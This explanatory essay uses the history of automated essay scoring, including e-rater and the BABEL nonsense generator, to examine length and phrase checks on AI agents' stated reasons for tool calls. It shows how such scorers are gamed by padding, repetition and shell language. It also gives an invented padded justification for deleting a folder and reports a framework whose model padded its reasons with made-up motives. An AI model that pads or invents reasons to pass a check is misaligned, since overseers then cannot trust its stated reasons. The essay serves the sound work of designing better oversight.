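# What automated essay scoring shows about checking AI explanations by length and wording

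## How essay scorers and explanation validators judge text by its surface

Automated essay scoring uses a computer program to grade written work. Research began in the United States in the mid-1960s, and by the 2000s testing organisations were using such programs on large exams, sometimes alongside a human reader. The programs work from surface features, which are properties a machine can count without understanding the text, such as its length or the rarity of its words.

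Some developers now make AI agents, which are language models that can use software tools to run commands, edit files or send messages, write down a reason before they act. A few lines of code then accept or reject that reason by its length and wording, much as an essay scorer judges an essay. Because people have decades of experience with writing aimed at essay scorers and very little with checks on agents, the history of essay scoring is a sensible place to look for what might go wrong with these checks.

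### Trins and proxes

Ellis Page, an educational psychologist at the University of Connecticut, started Project Essay Grade in December 1964. He used "trin" for an intrinsic quality that a teacher looks for in an essay, and "prox" for something a computer can measure that approximates it. Perelman (2020), in *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater*, quotes Page's 1966 example of diction. A computer of the time could not tell whether a word was apt in its sentence, but it could calculate what share of an essay's words were missing from a list of common words. Students with good diction probably use a less common vocabulary, so this share might serve as a prox for diction.

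Perelman, a critic of machine scoring at MIT, replaces Page's coinages with the more common terms "construct" and "proxy". The construct is the quality a test or check is meant to measure, such as writing ability in an exam or the soundness of an agent's reason. The proxy is a measurable feature used in its place because the two usually, but not always, occur together. A visitor who sees books on every wall of a house will guess that the owner reads a lot, and will usually be right, but Perelman points out that interior decorators can buy books by the shelf-foot. Gaming means raising a score or passing a check, intentionally or not, in a way that does not improve the construct. A student who pads an essay because they have learned that long essays do well is gaming the scorer.

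### From human grades to a formula

*Statistical and Linguistic Strategies in the Computer Grading of Essays* (Page, 1967) set out the basic method for building a feature-based scorer, which has changed little since. At least four teachers independently judged each of 272 essays by pupils in grades 8 to 12. Page's group guessed which countable features might correlate with those judgements and wrote programs to count them. Clerks typed the essays onto punched cards, and the computer turned each essay into thirty numbers. A multiple regression then found a weight for each number so that the weighted total matched the human grades as closely as possible.

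Some of the guesses were poor predictors of the teachers' grades. Having a title correlated with the grades at .04 and the number of paragraphs at .06, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. Measures based on words correlated more strongly, with average word length at .51, variation in word length at .53, and the number of common words at −.48. Essay length correlated at only .32 by itself, yet it received the largest weight of the thirty proxes in the final equation. Together, the proxes correlated at .71 with the grades.

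Page then fitted weights on 138 essays and used them to grade 138 others by different students. He printed the correlations among five judges, the computer and four humans, under the heading "Which One is the Computer?" The correlations range from .44 to .61, and the computer's do not stand out from the humans'.

The programs achieved this result using remarkably little of the text. They largely ignored word order, as Page acknowledged, so shuffling the words within each sentence would have left most of the thirty counts unchanged. Two of Page's colleagues also tried lists of phrases, similar to the phrase rules that developers now apply to agents. Donald Marcotte built a phrase analyser and found that common clichés had almost no bearing on how teachers judged these essays. Jack Hiller listed words and phrases that signal vagueness or opinionated writing, and essays that used more of them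 tended to get lower grades, as he had predicted. So a phrase list can carry some information, at least about pupils who presumably didn't know their phrases were being counted.

Three decades later, Page was still refining the program. He told Education Week (1995) that the aim was to measure the trins but that "the 'proxes' do a good job".

### e-rater as a weighted sum

The best-documented modern example is e-rater, which the testing organisation ETS has used since 1999. ETS develops the GRE, a test for admission to graduate school, and TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers. The first version of e-rater used regression to select a different handful of more than sixty features for each essay question. *Automated Essay Scoring With e-rater® V.2* (Attali and Burstein, 2006) describes a second version with a small fixed set, so readers can see what the program rewards. *Performance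 of a Generic Approach in Automated Essay Scoring* (Attali, Bridgeman and Trapani, 2010) gives average weights for three exam tasks. The weights below are for the GRE issue task, in which candidates argue for an opinion.

| Feature | What the program computes | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Organisation | Number of "discourse elements" it detects, such as an introduction, main ideas and supporting ideas | 30% |
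| Development | Average number of words in each element | 28% |
| Content (two features) | Similarity of the essay's words to those in essays that humans have already graded | 11% |
| Usage | Rate of errors such as a wrong article | 9% |
| Mechanics | Rate of errors such as misspellings | 8% |
| Word length | Average number of characters per word | 5% |
| Grammar | Rate of errors such as a verb that does not agree with its subject | 4% |
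| Vocabulary | Rarity of the words, from a frequency index | 4% |
| Style | Rate of faults such as overused words or very long sentences | 1% |

To combine features on different scales, the program first standardises each one. It takes the essay's value x, subtracts the average m for a reference set of essays, and divides by the standard deviation s, the usual measure of spread:

z = (x − m) / s

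The score is then a weighted sum of these standardised values:

score = a + b × (w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + wₙzₙ)

The w's are the weights in the table, and higher error rates lower the score. The constants a and b stretch and shift the result so that the machine's scores have the same average and spread as a single human reader's. An essay that is one standard deviation above average on development and average on everything else gains 0.28 inside the bracket, compared with 0.05 for the same advantage in word length.

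The table doesn't list essay length, but 58% of the weight rests on the number of elements and the average number of words in each, which multiply to roughly the essay's word count. Attali and Burstein write that they took great care to keep the features relatively independent of length, and in their 2006 description main points beyond the third earn nothing, which limits the effect. Length also affects the error rates. To avoid taking the logarithm of zero, the program adds one to every error count before dividing by the number of words. A flawless 400-word essay therefore gets an error rate of 1 in 400, half that of a flawless 200-word essay.

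Another configuration of version 2 used length more explicitly. In *Toward More Substantively Meaningful Automated Essay Scoring*, Ben-Simon and Bennett (2007) worked with twelve features, one of which was the total number of words, with a common default weight of 30%. They asked two committees of five writing experts what the weights ought to be. Before the experts saw the individual features, one committee gave length 11% and the other gave it 4% or 5%, depending on the essay question. The first committee then saw the statistical weights and raised its figure to 19%, while the second never saw them and lowered its figure to 2%. The experts also wanted far more weight on what the essay was about, giving it 26% to 35% in the first round, compared with 6% to 12% from the regression. With only ten people, these figures are suggestive at best, but the gap is wide. A regression identifies what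 predicts a reader's grade, which can differ from what the reader would defend as a reason for it.

### Why agreement with human readers is weak evidence

People usually defend an automated essay scorer by showing that it agrees with human readers, and e-rater does. On the GRE issue task, Attali and colleagues report a correlation of .74 between two human readers of the same essay and about .79 between e-rater and one of those readers, so e-rater predicted a reader's score better than a second reader did.

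Attali and Burstein report even stronger results. Using data from almost 2,000 school students who had each submitted two essays to Criterion, the company's classroom writing service, they estimated that human and machine scores would correlate at .97 if neither contained random error. This suggests that e-rater ranks ordinary students writing ordinary essays very much as human readers do.

The same paper gives the best reason to be careful with such figures. Attali and Burstein note that a program that considers only essay length can agree with human readers almost as well as human readers agree with each other. They add, "Clearly, such a system is not valid."

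A correlation describes only the essays in the sample, and most of those were good-faith text, meaning text written to do the task with no thought of satisfying a checker. Among people writing this way, those with more to say tend to write more, so length is evidence of ability. The regression picks up that pattern, but it cannot separate the features that earned the grade from those that merely accompanied them. Once a writer adds length on purpose, length may no longer indicate ability, and the training sample doesn't show how a human reader would have graded the longer essay. Testing the formula on new essays doesn't help if they come from the same sort of writer.

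In a 1995 article, Page and Nancy Petersen called this the "defensive" objection, that the computer may succeed only where everyone writes in good faith. In 2006, Attali and Burstein reviewed the evidence and found only one published study that had tested it directly. Meanwhile, ETS had two protections. A human reader graded every essay alongside e-rater on the GMAT, the business-school admission test, and a set of programs flagged odd-looking essays. Such a flag, which ETS calls an advisory, marks a machine score as unreliable and usually sends the essay to a person.

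ETS researchers Lee, Gentile and Kantor (2008) suggest in *Analytic Scoring of TOEFL® CBT Essays* that the ultimate test of e-rater may be how closely its process resembles the thinking of writing experts. E-rater does poorly by that standard. Attali and colleagues say that the version without content features assesses how an essay was written but not what was written. Putting those features back raised the correlation with human grades on the issue task only from .79 to .80, so leaving them out makes little difference as long as nobody takes advantage of the omission.

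### Reasons on demand

An agent acts by making tool calls, which are structured requests to run a program with specific inputs. Several developers have added a field for the agent's reason. Preloop, which sets policies for agents' tool calls, lets a developer write "justification: required" beside a tool. The agent must supply a reason before the tool can run, and the software logs the reason and shows it to any human who must approve the call. Mankind Technologies' *Embedded Explaining* describes a similar "why" field, in which the agent states its goal, why this tool is the best choice, why the call is necessary now and what it expects to happen. The motives it lists are sensible: users distrust decisions they don't understand, regulated industries often have to explain theirs, and agents may choose tools thoughtlessly.

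An explanation validator is a program that accepts or rejects the explanation an agent gives for an action. It is meant to catch the filler that a required explanation box invites. The simplest kind has two parts. A length floor rejects any text shorter than a set number of words or characters, on the theory that a very short reason is probably careless. A phrase filter requires certain words, such as "because", or bans others, such as stock phrases often used in place of thought. Some web forms apply the same kind of length floor by blocking submission until a comment has enough characters, and some programming tools apply a phrase filter by requiring a set prefix on the note attached to a code change.

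Such rules are easy to add. Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a shared standard in which each tool describes its valid input in a format called JSON Schema. The Agentic AI Foundation notes that software can use this description to reject invalid input before the tool does any work. JSON Schema has keywords for a minimum text length and for a pattern the text must match, so a developer can set a crude minimum length in characters with one line.

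Surface checks are also attractive because they cost little and give consistent results. *TellOnce* (2026), a paper on coding agents that learn lasting rules from a user's corrections, splits those rules by how a machine can check them. Ordinary code can check a directly computable rule with no extra call to a language model. A rule about meaning needs a language model as judge, which adds time and expense to every action and can be erratic. The documentation of a software library, FFAI's *Response Validation*, warns that vague criteria produce unreliable verdicts from such a judge and recommends measurable ones, such as requiring a response to list at least three items. A word count gives the same answer every time. Automated essay scoring had the same appeal. Attali and Burstein observe that e-rater, unlike a human reader, always gives the same essay the same score.

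Published examples of checking an agent's reasons with a minimum length and a phrase filter are hard to find, perhaps because people rarely write up code this small. The closest examples match only in part. FFAI's own example is a maximum word count, which a language model checks. *CAST* (2026), a paper on training agents that use tools, includes a prompt for a model that reviews an agent's action against a set of policies. The review has to begin "Let's verify step by step" and must not mention certain section headings by name. The prompt therefore requires one phrase and bans a few others, but it relies on the model to comply. *Explanation-Bound Tool Execution for AI Agents* (2026) describes a much stricter design, in which a server compares what the agent declares with the server's own records and ignores style.

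ConnectOnion, an agent framework, used to request a reason with each tool call. The reasons were longer than the useful result, repeated the user's request, and presented a made-up motive as fact. "Ask for a reason, and it will try to justify itself," the developers concluded about the model. They now ask for a short summary of the action instead. This is one team's experience, reported without figures, but it suggests that a model can pad its explanations even without a minimum length.

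### A specimen validator

Since real examples are scarce, an invented one will have to serve as the standard case. It accepts an explanation only if all of these hold, ignoring capital letters:

- the text has at least 40 words;
- it contains the phrase "this action is necessary because";
- it contains none of the phrases "as requested", "just in case" and "should be fine".

Each rule has a plausible rationale. Forty words are enough to state a goal and some evidence, the required phrase prompts the agent to name a cause, and the banned phrases are typical of someone who hasn't thought about the risk.

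*TellOnce* gives this code comment as an example of a rationale worth preserving: "Legacy proxy drops idle connections; retry once." The comment names a fault and a remedy in seven words, but the specimen validator would reject it on two counts. An agent might give this explanation for deleting a folder: "This action is necessary because the current state of the system calls for it. After careful consideration of the available options, deleting the folder is the most suitable step, and it will help to bring the overall task to a successful and timely conclusion." The validator would accept this because it has 44 words, contains the required phrase and avoids the prohibited ones, even though it gives no reason for deleting the folder.

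Like e-rater, the validator uses proxies, but it lacks the part of e-rater that ties them to human judgement. Page had 272 graded essays before choosing any weights. A developer who sets a 40-word minimum usually hasn't collected a few hundred explanations, had people grade them for soundness and looked at whether the short ones were worse. The number may be a good one, but nobody has checked. A weighted sum can also continue to raise the score as paragraphs get longer, whereas a minimum gives no credit for words beyond the fortieth. The minimum therefore creates a strong incentive to reach 40 words but less pressure to write more.

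The largest difference is probably what happens after a failure. A student who gets a low mark in an exam learns nothing about the scoring formula and may never sit the test again. An agent typically gets an error message and another try. tianpan.co's *Be Strict in What Your Tools Accept* (2026), an engineer's blog post, recommends this approach because a rejected call takes only milliseconds and a few hundred tokens (the word fragments that language models process), and a model told which field failed and why will nearly always fix its call on the first retry. This is excellent advice for a misspelt date or a missing file name, because the tool only needs the field to be filled in correctly. But if the message is "explanation must be at least 40 words", the easiest correction is to add words.

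## The 2001 challenge to e-rater and the value of length

Before ETS began using e-rater on the GRE in 2008, it invited people to write essays that the program would score wrongly. *Stumping E-Rater* (Powers, Burstein and colleagues, 2001) reported the results. Five years later, Attali and Burstein could find no other published test of bad-faith writing. The study was small and used an early version of the program, but its writers had a description of how the scoring worked, which exam candidates usually lack.

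### Writing essays to mislead the program

*The Research Foundation for the GRE revised General Test* (Wendler and Bridgeman, 2014), a collection of ETS research summaries, describes the study's design. Twenty-seven people took part, including students, linguistics professors and some of ETS's own writing-assessment specialists. Each received two GRE essay questions and a description of e-rater's techniques, including specific cue words it looked for. The researchers asked them to write two essays for each question, one that e-rater would score too high and one that it would score too low, and to explain why they expected those scores. Not everyone wrote all four essays, and the participants produced 63 in total.

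Two trained readers then scored the essays from 1 to 6 using the normal GRE criteria. They knew the general purpose of the study but not what any particular writer was attempting. The researchers treated the readers' average score as the score each essay deserved and compared e-rater's score with it.

The two readers' scores were within one point of each other 92% of the time, but e-rater's were within one point of a reader's only about 65% of the time. The readers' scores correlated at .82 with each other, while e-rater's correlated at .42 with one reader's and .37 with the other's. The same team had tested e-rater on essays by about 1,700 prospective graduate students who were not trying to mislead it, and e-rater came within one point of a reader 93% of the time, compared with 99% for two readers. The essays written to mislead e-rater therefore lowered its agreement with readers much more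 than they lowered the readers' agreement with each other.

The writers were far better at getting e-rater to overrate essays than to underrate them. E-rater overrated 26 of the 30 essays they expected it to overrate, including eight by two points or more. It underrated only 10 of the 24 they expected it to underrate, and never by more than two points.

Repetition produced the largest gaps between e-rater's scores and the readers'. Some writers pasted in the same set of paragraphs several times. Others repeated one paragraph, slightly rewording its first sentence, changing a few key words and reordering the other sentences. According to *Machine Scoring Fails the Test*, a 2013 statement against machine scoring by the National Council of Teachers of English, some essays with repeated paragraphs got a 6 from e-rater and very low scores from the readers. Essays that used the question's key phrases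 to agree with it, instead of analysing it as asked, got the same scores. Essays that rambled or used faulty logic could also score well with e-rater if they had enough relevant vocabulary and complex sentences.

Repetition works because copying preserves most of what a feature-based program counts. Ten copies of a clean paragraph have the same error rate and share of topic words as one, but the essay is ten times as long. A human reader notices the repetition by the second copy. The later version of e-rater described by Attali and Burstein should make it somewhat harder to inflate scores this way, because it limits the credit for extra main points and copying a paragraph doesn't change the average length of an element.

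### Why raising a score was easier than lowering one

A writer can easily get an undeservedly high score by keeping the features that the program counts and leaving out the thought. Getting an undeservedly low score is hard, because the essay must impress trained readers without those features, and most good exam essays are reasonably long, organised and correctly spelt. According to NCTE, the writers who managed it used subtle transitions between ideas or frequent literary allusions. A reader may enjoy these, but a program can't detect them with a list of cue words.

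The program's scores also clustered around the middle of the scale more than the readers' did. A scorer that rarely gives a 1 will probably score a deliberately terrible essay too high. The same clustering should have lowered the score of an outstanding essay, but writing an outstanding essay takes more effort than writing a terrible one. Clustering can't explain why a repeated paragraph would get a 6, so the program must have been giving higher scores for the repetition or something that came with it.

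Powers and colleagues warned only that e-rater might score essays inaccurately if it were used alone in a high-stakes test, and they used its failures to guide improvements.

### When length is evidence of quality

Repeating paragraphs exploited essay length, which is quite a good proxy under exam conditions. GRE candidates first see the question when the clock starts, so the length of their essays partly reflects how quickly they think of examples and how easily they write in English.

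ETS saw how strong this relationship could be when it reviewed e-rater's length limit. The program had flagged any essay over 800 words as unsuitable for machine scoring. Wendler and Bridgeman report that most of the flagged essays had between 800 and 1,000 words. Among those, readers had given the top score to 35% of the essays on the issue task and 74% of those on the argument task, in which candidates assess the logic of a short passage. ETS raised the limit to 1,000 words.

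In *Construct Validity, Length, Score, and Time in Holistically Graded Writing Assessments*, Perelman argues that length predicts human scores largely because the exam is rushed. He compares how well it predicts them when students have different amounts of time. He measures this by shared variance, the square of the correlation, which is the proportion of the variation in scores that length can account for. The table also gives the corresponding correlations.

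| Conditions | Shared variance | Equivalent correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 25 minutes | 40–60% | .63–.77 |
| One hour | About 20% | About .45 |
| 72 hours | 10% or less | .32 or less |
| Untimed psychology essays with a 1,250-word limit | 1.7% | .13 |

Perelman's explanation is that a short timed test asks for an opinion on something the student may never have thought about and usually doesn't say how long the answer should be. Most academic and professional writing, by contrast, has an expected length and a subject the writer knows. Within the expected range, he says, longer papers are on the whole no better than shorter ones.

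These figures don't isolate the effect of time. Perelman combined College Board reports, another researcher's study and data from his own assessments at MIT, so the students and readers changed along with the time limit. A word limit also lowers the correlation, because if every paper in a class has between 1,100 and 1,250 words, length varies too little to predict much. *Wordiness* (Powers, 2005) reviewed earlier research on length and quality and suggested study designs that might show whether length threatens a test's validity. Perelman cites that review as further support, since the effect of length appears to shrink when students write about something they know.

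Whichever explanation is right, the conditions that make length informative in an exam essay are mostly missing when an AI agent explains an action. The agent isn't short of time, it can write 400 words almost as easily as 40, and it is writing about its own next step. Longer explanations may still be better on average, but the exam results give little reason to expect that.

ETS's own research suggests that e-rater gives length too much weight even in an exam. Perelman cites a 2008 study by Yigal Attali and Donald Powers, which found that e-rater's organisation and development features tracked word count so closely that word count could replace both. In another study, which Wendler and Bridgeman summarise, five expert readers rescored essays on which e-rater and the original readers had disagreed most. The researchers concluded that e-rater gave too much weight to length, too little to language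 errors and occasionally too little to content.

They also noticed a difference in method that helps explain this. The readers seemed to apply conditional rules, whereas e-rater adds up weighted features. A reader might decide, for example, that an essay that never addresses the question can't earn more than a 2, however fluent it is. In a weighted sum, no single failing caps the score, so enough length can make up for a missing argument.

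### The dispute over the 2012 Hewlett trial

The best-known public comparison of commercial scorers did not include deliberate attempts to game them. In 2012, Mark Shermis and Ben Hamner reported on a competition sponsored by the William and Flora Hewlett Foundation, in which nine testing companies' programs scored 22,029 answers from state exams. Human readers had already scored the answers, which came from six states and fell into eight sets. Shermis and Hamner concluded that the programs scored similarly to human readers, and the press reported this widely. One headline was "A Win for the Robo-Readers".

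Perelman (2024), in *Critique of Mark D. Shermis and Ben Hamner*, objects that the study judged human readers by their agreement with each other but judged the programs by their agreement with a "resolved score", the official mark derived from the readers' scores. In four of the eight sets, which held 55% of the answers, the resolved score was the higher of the two readers' scores whenever they differed.

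This rule favours a program that has learned to round up. Suppose an answer's true quality is 3.4 and two readers must each give it a whole-number score. Perelman lists the likely pairs as 3 and 3, 3 and 4, 4 and 3, and 4 and 4. Three of the four resolve to 4. A program trained on resolved scores can learn to give a 4, while each reader is only trying to judge the answer.

In one set, the comparison was fair because the first reader's score was the resolved score, so the second reader and the programs had the same target. For ideas, organisation and style, the second reader matched that score exactly 76% of the time, compared with 55% to 70% for the programs. For grammar and spelling, the second reader matched it 73% of the time and the programs 55% to 69%. Results in other sets were mixed. On one set of reading-comprehension answers, the median program matched the resolved score 68% of the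 time and the readers matched each other only 59% of the time, but that set used the higher-score rule.

Perelman's case against the headline claim is strong, although he calls the evidence that people did better inconclusive. Shermis and Hamner reported no tests of statistical significance, and Perelman cites a 2013 press report in which Shermis said that major vendors had made the absence of such tests a condition of taking part. Many of the answers were also very short. Five of the eight sets averaged between 99 and 173 words, and four of the sets were marked on understanding a text rather than on writing. One of the project's managers defended including short answers by saying that the states themselves classed them as essays.

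The dispute has little bearing on gaming, though, because both sides were arguing about how closely programs match readers on answers that students wrote for an ordinary exam. E-rater had also matched readers closely on ordinary essays, and it still gave top marks to repeated paragraphs.

### Short text that is good

Relying on length can also penalise good writing that happens to be short. Critics of machine scoring like to use Lincoln's Gettysburg Address as an example. Bangor Daily News' *The danger in computer grading* (2013) printed the speech with imaginary corrections from a grading program, which replaced "four score and seven" with "eighty-seven" and recommended "ancestors" over "fathers". Some people also claim that a real program gave the speech a low score, but it is hard to find a documented test that names the program and the essay question.

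A low score is still a reasonable guess. The speech has only about 270 words in a few paragraphs, most of its words are short and common, and Lincoln repeats several of them for effect. Under the GRE weights given earlier, all of this would lower its score. But the speech wasn't written to answer an exam question, so a human GRE reader might well give it a poor score too.

The essays that e-rater underrated in 2001 are better evidence, because their writers were answering GRE questions and trained readers scored the essays by GRE standards. E-rater scored six of the ten at least one point lower than the readers did, on a six-point scale. A difference that large matters to the writers, but the essays were few and all written to make e-rater underrate them, so they don't show how often ordinary candidates lose a point or more this way.

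### Shell language

Padding can also consist of generic sentences that would fit almost any question, which ETS researchers call "shell language". An essay might say that the argument rests on several unsupported assumptions that deserve careful examination, but never name one. Shell language overlaps with the memorised templates that became a problem on the Pearson Test of English.

In *Length of Textual Response as a Construct-Irrelevant Response Strategy*, Bejar, VanWinkle and colleagues (2013) used a program to detect shell language in more than 200,000 GRE issue and argument essays. They compared its output with the judgement of two scoring experts and concluded that it worked well. They then used it to choose essays for rescoring, to see whether shell language had affected the original scores.

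Bejar and colleagues found no evidence that the filler had raised the essays' scores. The essays did get lower scores when they were rescored, but the researchers attribute this to leniency in the original scoring. The result is reassuring for the GRE, but less so for automated scoring. By the time of the study, human readers set the official GRE scores and e-rater only checked them. If the essays were scored under that system, the finding mainly shows that the filler didn't fool trained readers.

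Other GRE data suggest that e-rater may have given too much credit to long, memorised passages. Wendler and Bridgeman report on 4,005 issue essays written at test centres in mainland China in 2009 and 2010, which averaged 2.96 from human readers and 3.41 from e-rater. In Taiwan, where candidates speak the same language, the averages were almost identical, at 2.76 from human readers and 2.73 from e-rater. ETS researchers suggested, as one possible explanation, that coaching schools in mainland China encouraged students to memorise long passages of generic, grammatically correct text. Human readers were trained to mark down off-topic material, which e-rater was less able to recognise.

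Ramineni and Williamson (2018) examined these gaps further in *Understanding Mean Score Differences Between the e-rater Automated Scoring Engine and Humans*. In a passage quoted in TOEFL Resources' *TOEFL Gangnam Style Part Four*, they reported that raters often found shell text mixed with wording from the question in essays from China, particularly on the argument task. These essays filled three paragraphs but lacked ideas.

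This evidence doesn't show how much of the gap was due to shell language, because the issue essays from China were also longer than average and e-rater overvalued length whatever its source. A cleaner test would add filler to some essays, leave matching essays unchanged and compare the scores.

### Flags and a second reader

ETS responded to the 2001 study partly by adding advisories for the kinds of repetition that had earned the highest scores. Other filters look for essays that share very few words with the question or keep repeating the same content words.

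ETS tested a set of these flags on GRE essays from 2006 and 2007, as part of an evaluation that used more than 750,000 responses. According to Wendler and Bridgeman, flags for repetition, irrelevance, unsuitable length and an excessive number of problems together caught 96% of the issue responses that readers had scored 0, and 93% of such argument responses. The flags sent only about 1% of issue essays and 3% of argument essays for an extra human reading. However, a score of 0 is for a response that doesn't address the question at all, which is easier to catch than an essay that stays on topic and repeats one point six times in slightly different words. These results don't show whether newer scorers need such flags, but *Measuring What Matters—or What's Convenient?* (Walsh and Ivan, 2026) is among the studies that have tested scorers built on language models for similar weaknesses.

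The stronger protection was to stop using e-rater's score as part of the grade. In 2014, a human reader and e-rater each scored every GRE essay. If the two scores differed by half a point or less, the human score became final. If they differed by more, a second person read the essay and ETS averaged the two human scores, calling on another reader if those were more than a point apart.

William Monaghan and Brent Bridgeman, two of the ETS researchers who describe the system, accept that clever nonsense can fool an automated scorer. They reply that this objection assumes no human reader is involved. Under the GRE rule, an essay made of repeated paragraphs might get a 6 from e-rater and a 1 from the reader, but the 6 would only bring in another reader. The rule also protects a short, original essay that e-rater underrates.

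ETS gave up a little accuracy to get this protection. Bridgeman studied 5,950 people who had taken the GRE writing test twice, using scores from one sitting to predict the final human score from the other.

| Scoring method for each essay | Predictions within half a point |
|---|---|
| One human reader | 72.9% |
| One human reader, checked by e-rater | 75.5% |
| Two human readers | 76.6% |
| One human reader and e-rater combined | 77.7% |

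Combining e-rater's score with the human reader's gave the best predictions, slightly better than using two human readers. ETS still chose the checking rule, partly because e-rater scored some groups of candidates differently from human readers. This safer design did slightly worse on ordinary essays than combining the scores, so a developer looking only at agreement figures would have combined them.

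The rule also takes a good deal of human time, because every essay needs at least one reader. ETS expected 41% of issue essays and 47% of argument essays to need more than one, so the rule would still save more than half of the second readings.

Some weak essays can still get through. If e-rater and a tired or lenient reader both give a padded essay a 5, nobody looks at it again. Under the older system of two human readers, a second person would have seen it. The check therefore works best when people and the program make different mistakes, but length may sway both. It also requires a competent person to read every text, an expense that a developer usually hopes to avoid by checking an agent's explanations automatically.

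## Rare words and generated nonsense: the BABEL essays

Padding exploits the features that account for most of e-rater's weighting. Average word length and vocabulary rarity together account for only 9% on the GRE issue task, but a student can prepare for them by memorising a list of impressive words. In 2012 the New York Times joked in a headline that anyone facing a machine grader should "just keep obfuscating mellifluously". ETS researchers later tested the idea by changing a few words in each essay, and critics of machine scoring tested it with whole essays of gibberish.

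### Swapping in longer words

Isaac Bejar, Michael Flor and colleagues (2014), in *On the Vulnerability of Automated Scoring to Construct-Irrelevant Response Strategies*, simulated candidates who write a GRE essay as usual and then spend a few minutes replacing ordinary words with longer, rarer synonyms. A computer made the swaps in real essays on eight questions, changing up to 5% of the words, or about 25 in a 500-word essay, which is few enough to memorise. The researchers drew each simulated candidate's list from a pool of 701 substitutes, because ETS could easily catch the trick if everybody used the same words.

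The swaps left the e-rater score unchanged for 80 to 90% of the essays, according to Cahill, Chodorow and Flor (2018), in *Developing an e-rater Advisory to Detect Babel-generated Essays*. Low-scoring essays had a 10% to 15% chance of gaining at least a point on the six-point scale, while the chance of losing a point reached almost 30% for higher-scoring ones. This may be partly because an essay that already has a 6 cannot score any higher.

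Under the e-rater formula, the gains should be small. If each substitute is four letters longer than the word it replaces, changing 5% of the words raises the average word length by 0.2 letters, and that feature has a weight of 5%. Bejar and Flor's team wanted to illustrate a weakness rather than find the best way to exploit it, so a candidate who substituted words more aggressively might have gained more.

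Some scorers may also be easier to fool than e-rater. Higgins and Heilman (2014), in *Managing What We Can Measure*, altered short exam answers by making them longer, reusing words from the question or adding general academic vocabulary. They ran the altered answers through three open-source scoring programs. Some of the simple changes had large effects, and the programs differed greatly in vulnerability. Higgins and Heilman concluded that researchers can't estimate a scorer's vulnerability from its design alone and have to test it by attacking the scorer.

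### A program that writes gibberish

Perelman writes in *BABEL Generator* that the usual reply to his earlier attempts to fool scoring programs was that expert writers could do it but students could not. He decided to test this with a computer, which he considered less intelligent than any student. In 2014 he and three undergraduates, Louis Sobel and Damien Jiang of MIT and Milo Beckman of Harvard, built the Basic Automatic BS Essay Language Generator, or BABEL.

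The team met once a week and had a working program in four weeks. They designed it largely around the features that Attali and Burstein had published for e-rater. A user enters one to three keywords, and the program returns about 500 words of grammatical-looking nonsense. The team hasn't described the method in detail, but Cahill and colleagues trace it to the Dada Engine, which generates random text from a grammar, a set of rules for building sentences out of interchangeable parts. The reused parts are easy to spot. An essay about careers and another about vacations both state that their subject "has not, and in all likelihood never will be" one thing or another.

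An essay generated from the keywords "snow" and "holidays" includes the question "Why is holiday so boisterous to gluttony?" This is nonsense because the words don't belong together. Cahill and colleagues point out that the rare words aren't the cause, since "Why is holiday so rowdy to greed?" is no clearer.

BABEL essays got high scores from all four scoring programs that the team could reach:

- e-rater;
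- LightSide;
- My Access, a classroom version of Vantage Technologies' IntelliMetric;
- EASE, which MIT developed for the online-course provider edX.

Perelman says they succeeded on the first try. One scoring product gave an essay about privacy 5.4 out of 6, according to *No, Software Still Can't Grade Student Essays*, an NEPC commentary by the English teacher Peter Greene.

The team couldn't test Pearson's Intelligent Essay Assessor. Perelman says a Pearson vice president refused him access in 2012 because he wanted "to show why it doesn't work". ETS would let him use e-rater directly only if he signed an agreement allowing the company to review his publications first, and he declined. So the team paid to use Score It Now, an ETS practice website where e-rater marks sample GRE essays.

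### Thirty-eight practice essays

Perelman submitted BABEL essays to the practice site in pairs, one for the issue task and one for the argument task. To get close to the 1,000-word limit, he generated two essays from the same keywords and randomly interleaved their paragraphs. He published the word count of every essay and the scores of the 38 that received one. The table below groups the essays by length.

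| Words | Essays | Scored 4 | Scored 5 | Scored 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 481–536 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 558–896 | 8 | 0 | 7 | 1 |
| 910–946 | 5 | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| 950–999 | 21 | 0 | 7 | 14 |

No essay scored below 4, and 16 of the 38 got the top score. Fourteen of those 16 had between 950 and 999 words. Feedback on top-scoring essays included the comment that the writer "articulates a clear and insightful position on the issue".

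The table is unusually good evidence about length because the essays had no meaning at any length, so better reasoning can't explain the rise from 4 to 6. But the experiment was small, and Perelman was trying for high scores, not testing length systematically. The longer essays also had more paragraphs, which e-rater probably counted as better organisation.

One essay had 1,071 words, and e-rater gave it a 0 with an advisory that it was too long to score accurately. If Perelman had cut it to 999 words, it would presumably have scored as well as the others.

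No human reader stood behind e-rater on the practice site, as one does on the real GRE, so the scores describe the program alone.

### Why extreme values scored well

Cahill and Flor worked at ETS, and Martin Chodorow, a professor at Hunter College, had helped run the 2001 challenge. They investigated what e-rater was responding to, using far more essays than Perelman had used. They picked 100 questions from three high-stakes exams, 20 for each of five writing tasks. They then chose keywords for each question by hand and had BABEL generate at least 1,000 essays per question. The paper doesn't name the exams, but Perelman identifies them, with varying confidence, as the GRE, the Praxis test for prospective teachers and TOEFL.

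E-rater's 2014 version gave most of these essays a 4 or a 5. None of them triggered an advisory.

The researchers then collected real essays on the same questions, choosing them so that their e-rater scores had roughly the same distribution as the BABEL essays' scores. For each feature, they measured how far apart the two groups were with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic:

D = the largest value of |F₁(x) − F₂(x)|

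Here F₁(x) is the share of BABEL essays whose value on the feature is x or lower, and F₂(x) is the same share for the real essays. D is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. The table gives the lowest and highest D across the five tasks with the 2016 version of e-rater.

| Feature | D |
|---|---|
| Vocabulary rarity | 1.00 on every task |
| Grammaticality, estimated from how common the word sequences are | 0.97–1.00 |
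| Word length | 0.97–0.99 |
| Word combinations and prepositions | 0.93–0.99 |
| Grammar errors | 0.75–0.93 |
| Usage errors | 0.56–0.75 |
| Discourse coherence | 0.22–0.88 |
| Organisation | 0.39–0.77 |
| Development | 0.26–0.77 |
| Sentence variety | 0.17–0.43 |
| Mechanics | 0.21–0.37 |

A BABEL essay and a student's essay could therefore have the same score but very different vocabulary. The BABEL essays differed much less from the students' essays in mechanics, which makes sense because the program doesn't make spelling mistakes and good students make few.

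Cahill and colleagues suggest that e-rater gave high scores because it used only the value of each feature, without regard to how that value compared with the range found in real essays. The formula from the first section shows how this could happen. Suppose an essay is average on everything except vocabulary and word length, where it is eight standard deviations above average, further than any real student is likely to get. With weights of 4% and 5%, those two features add

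0.04 × 8 + 0.05 × 8 = 0.72

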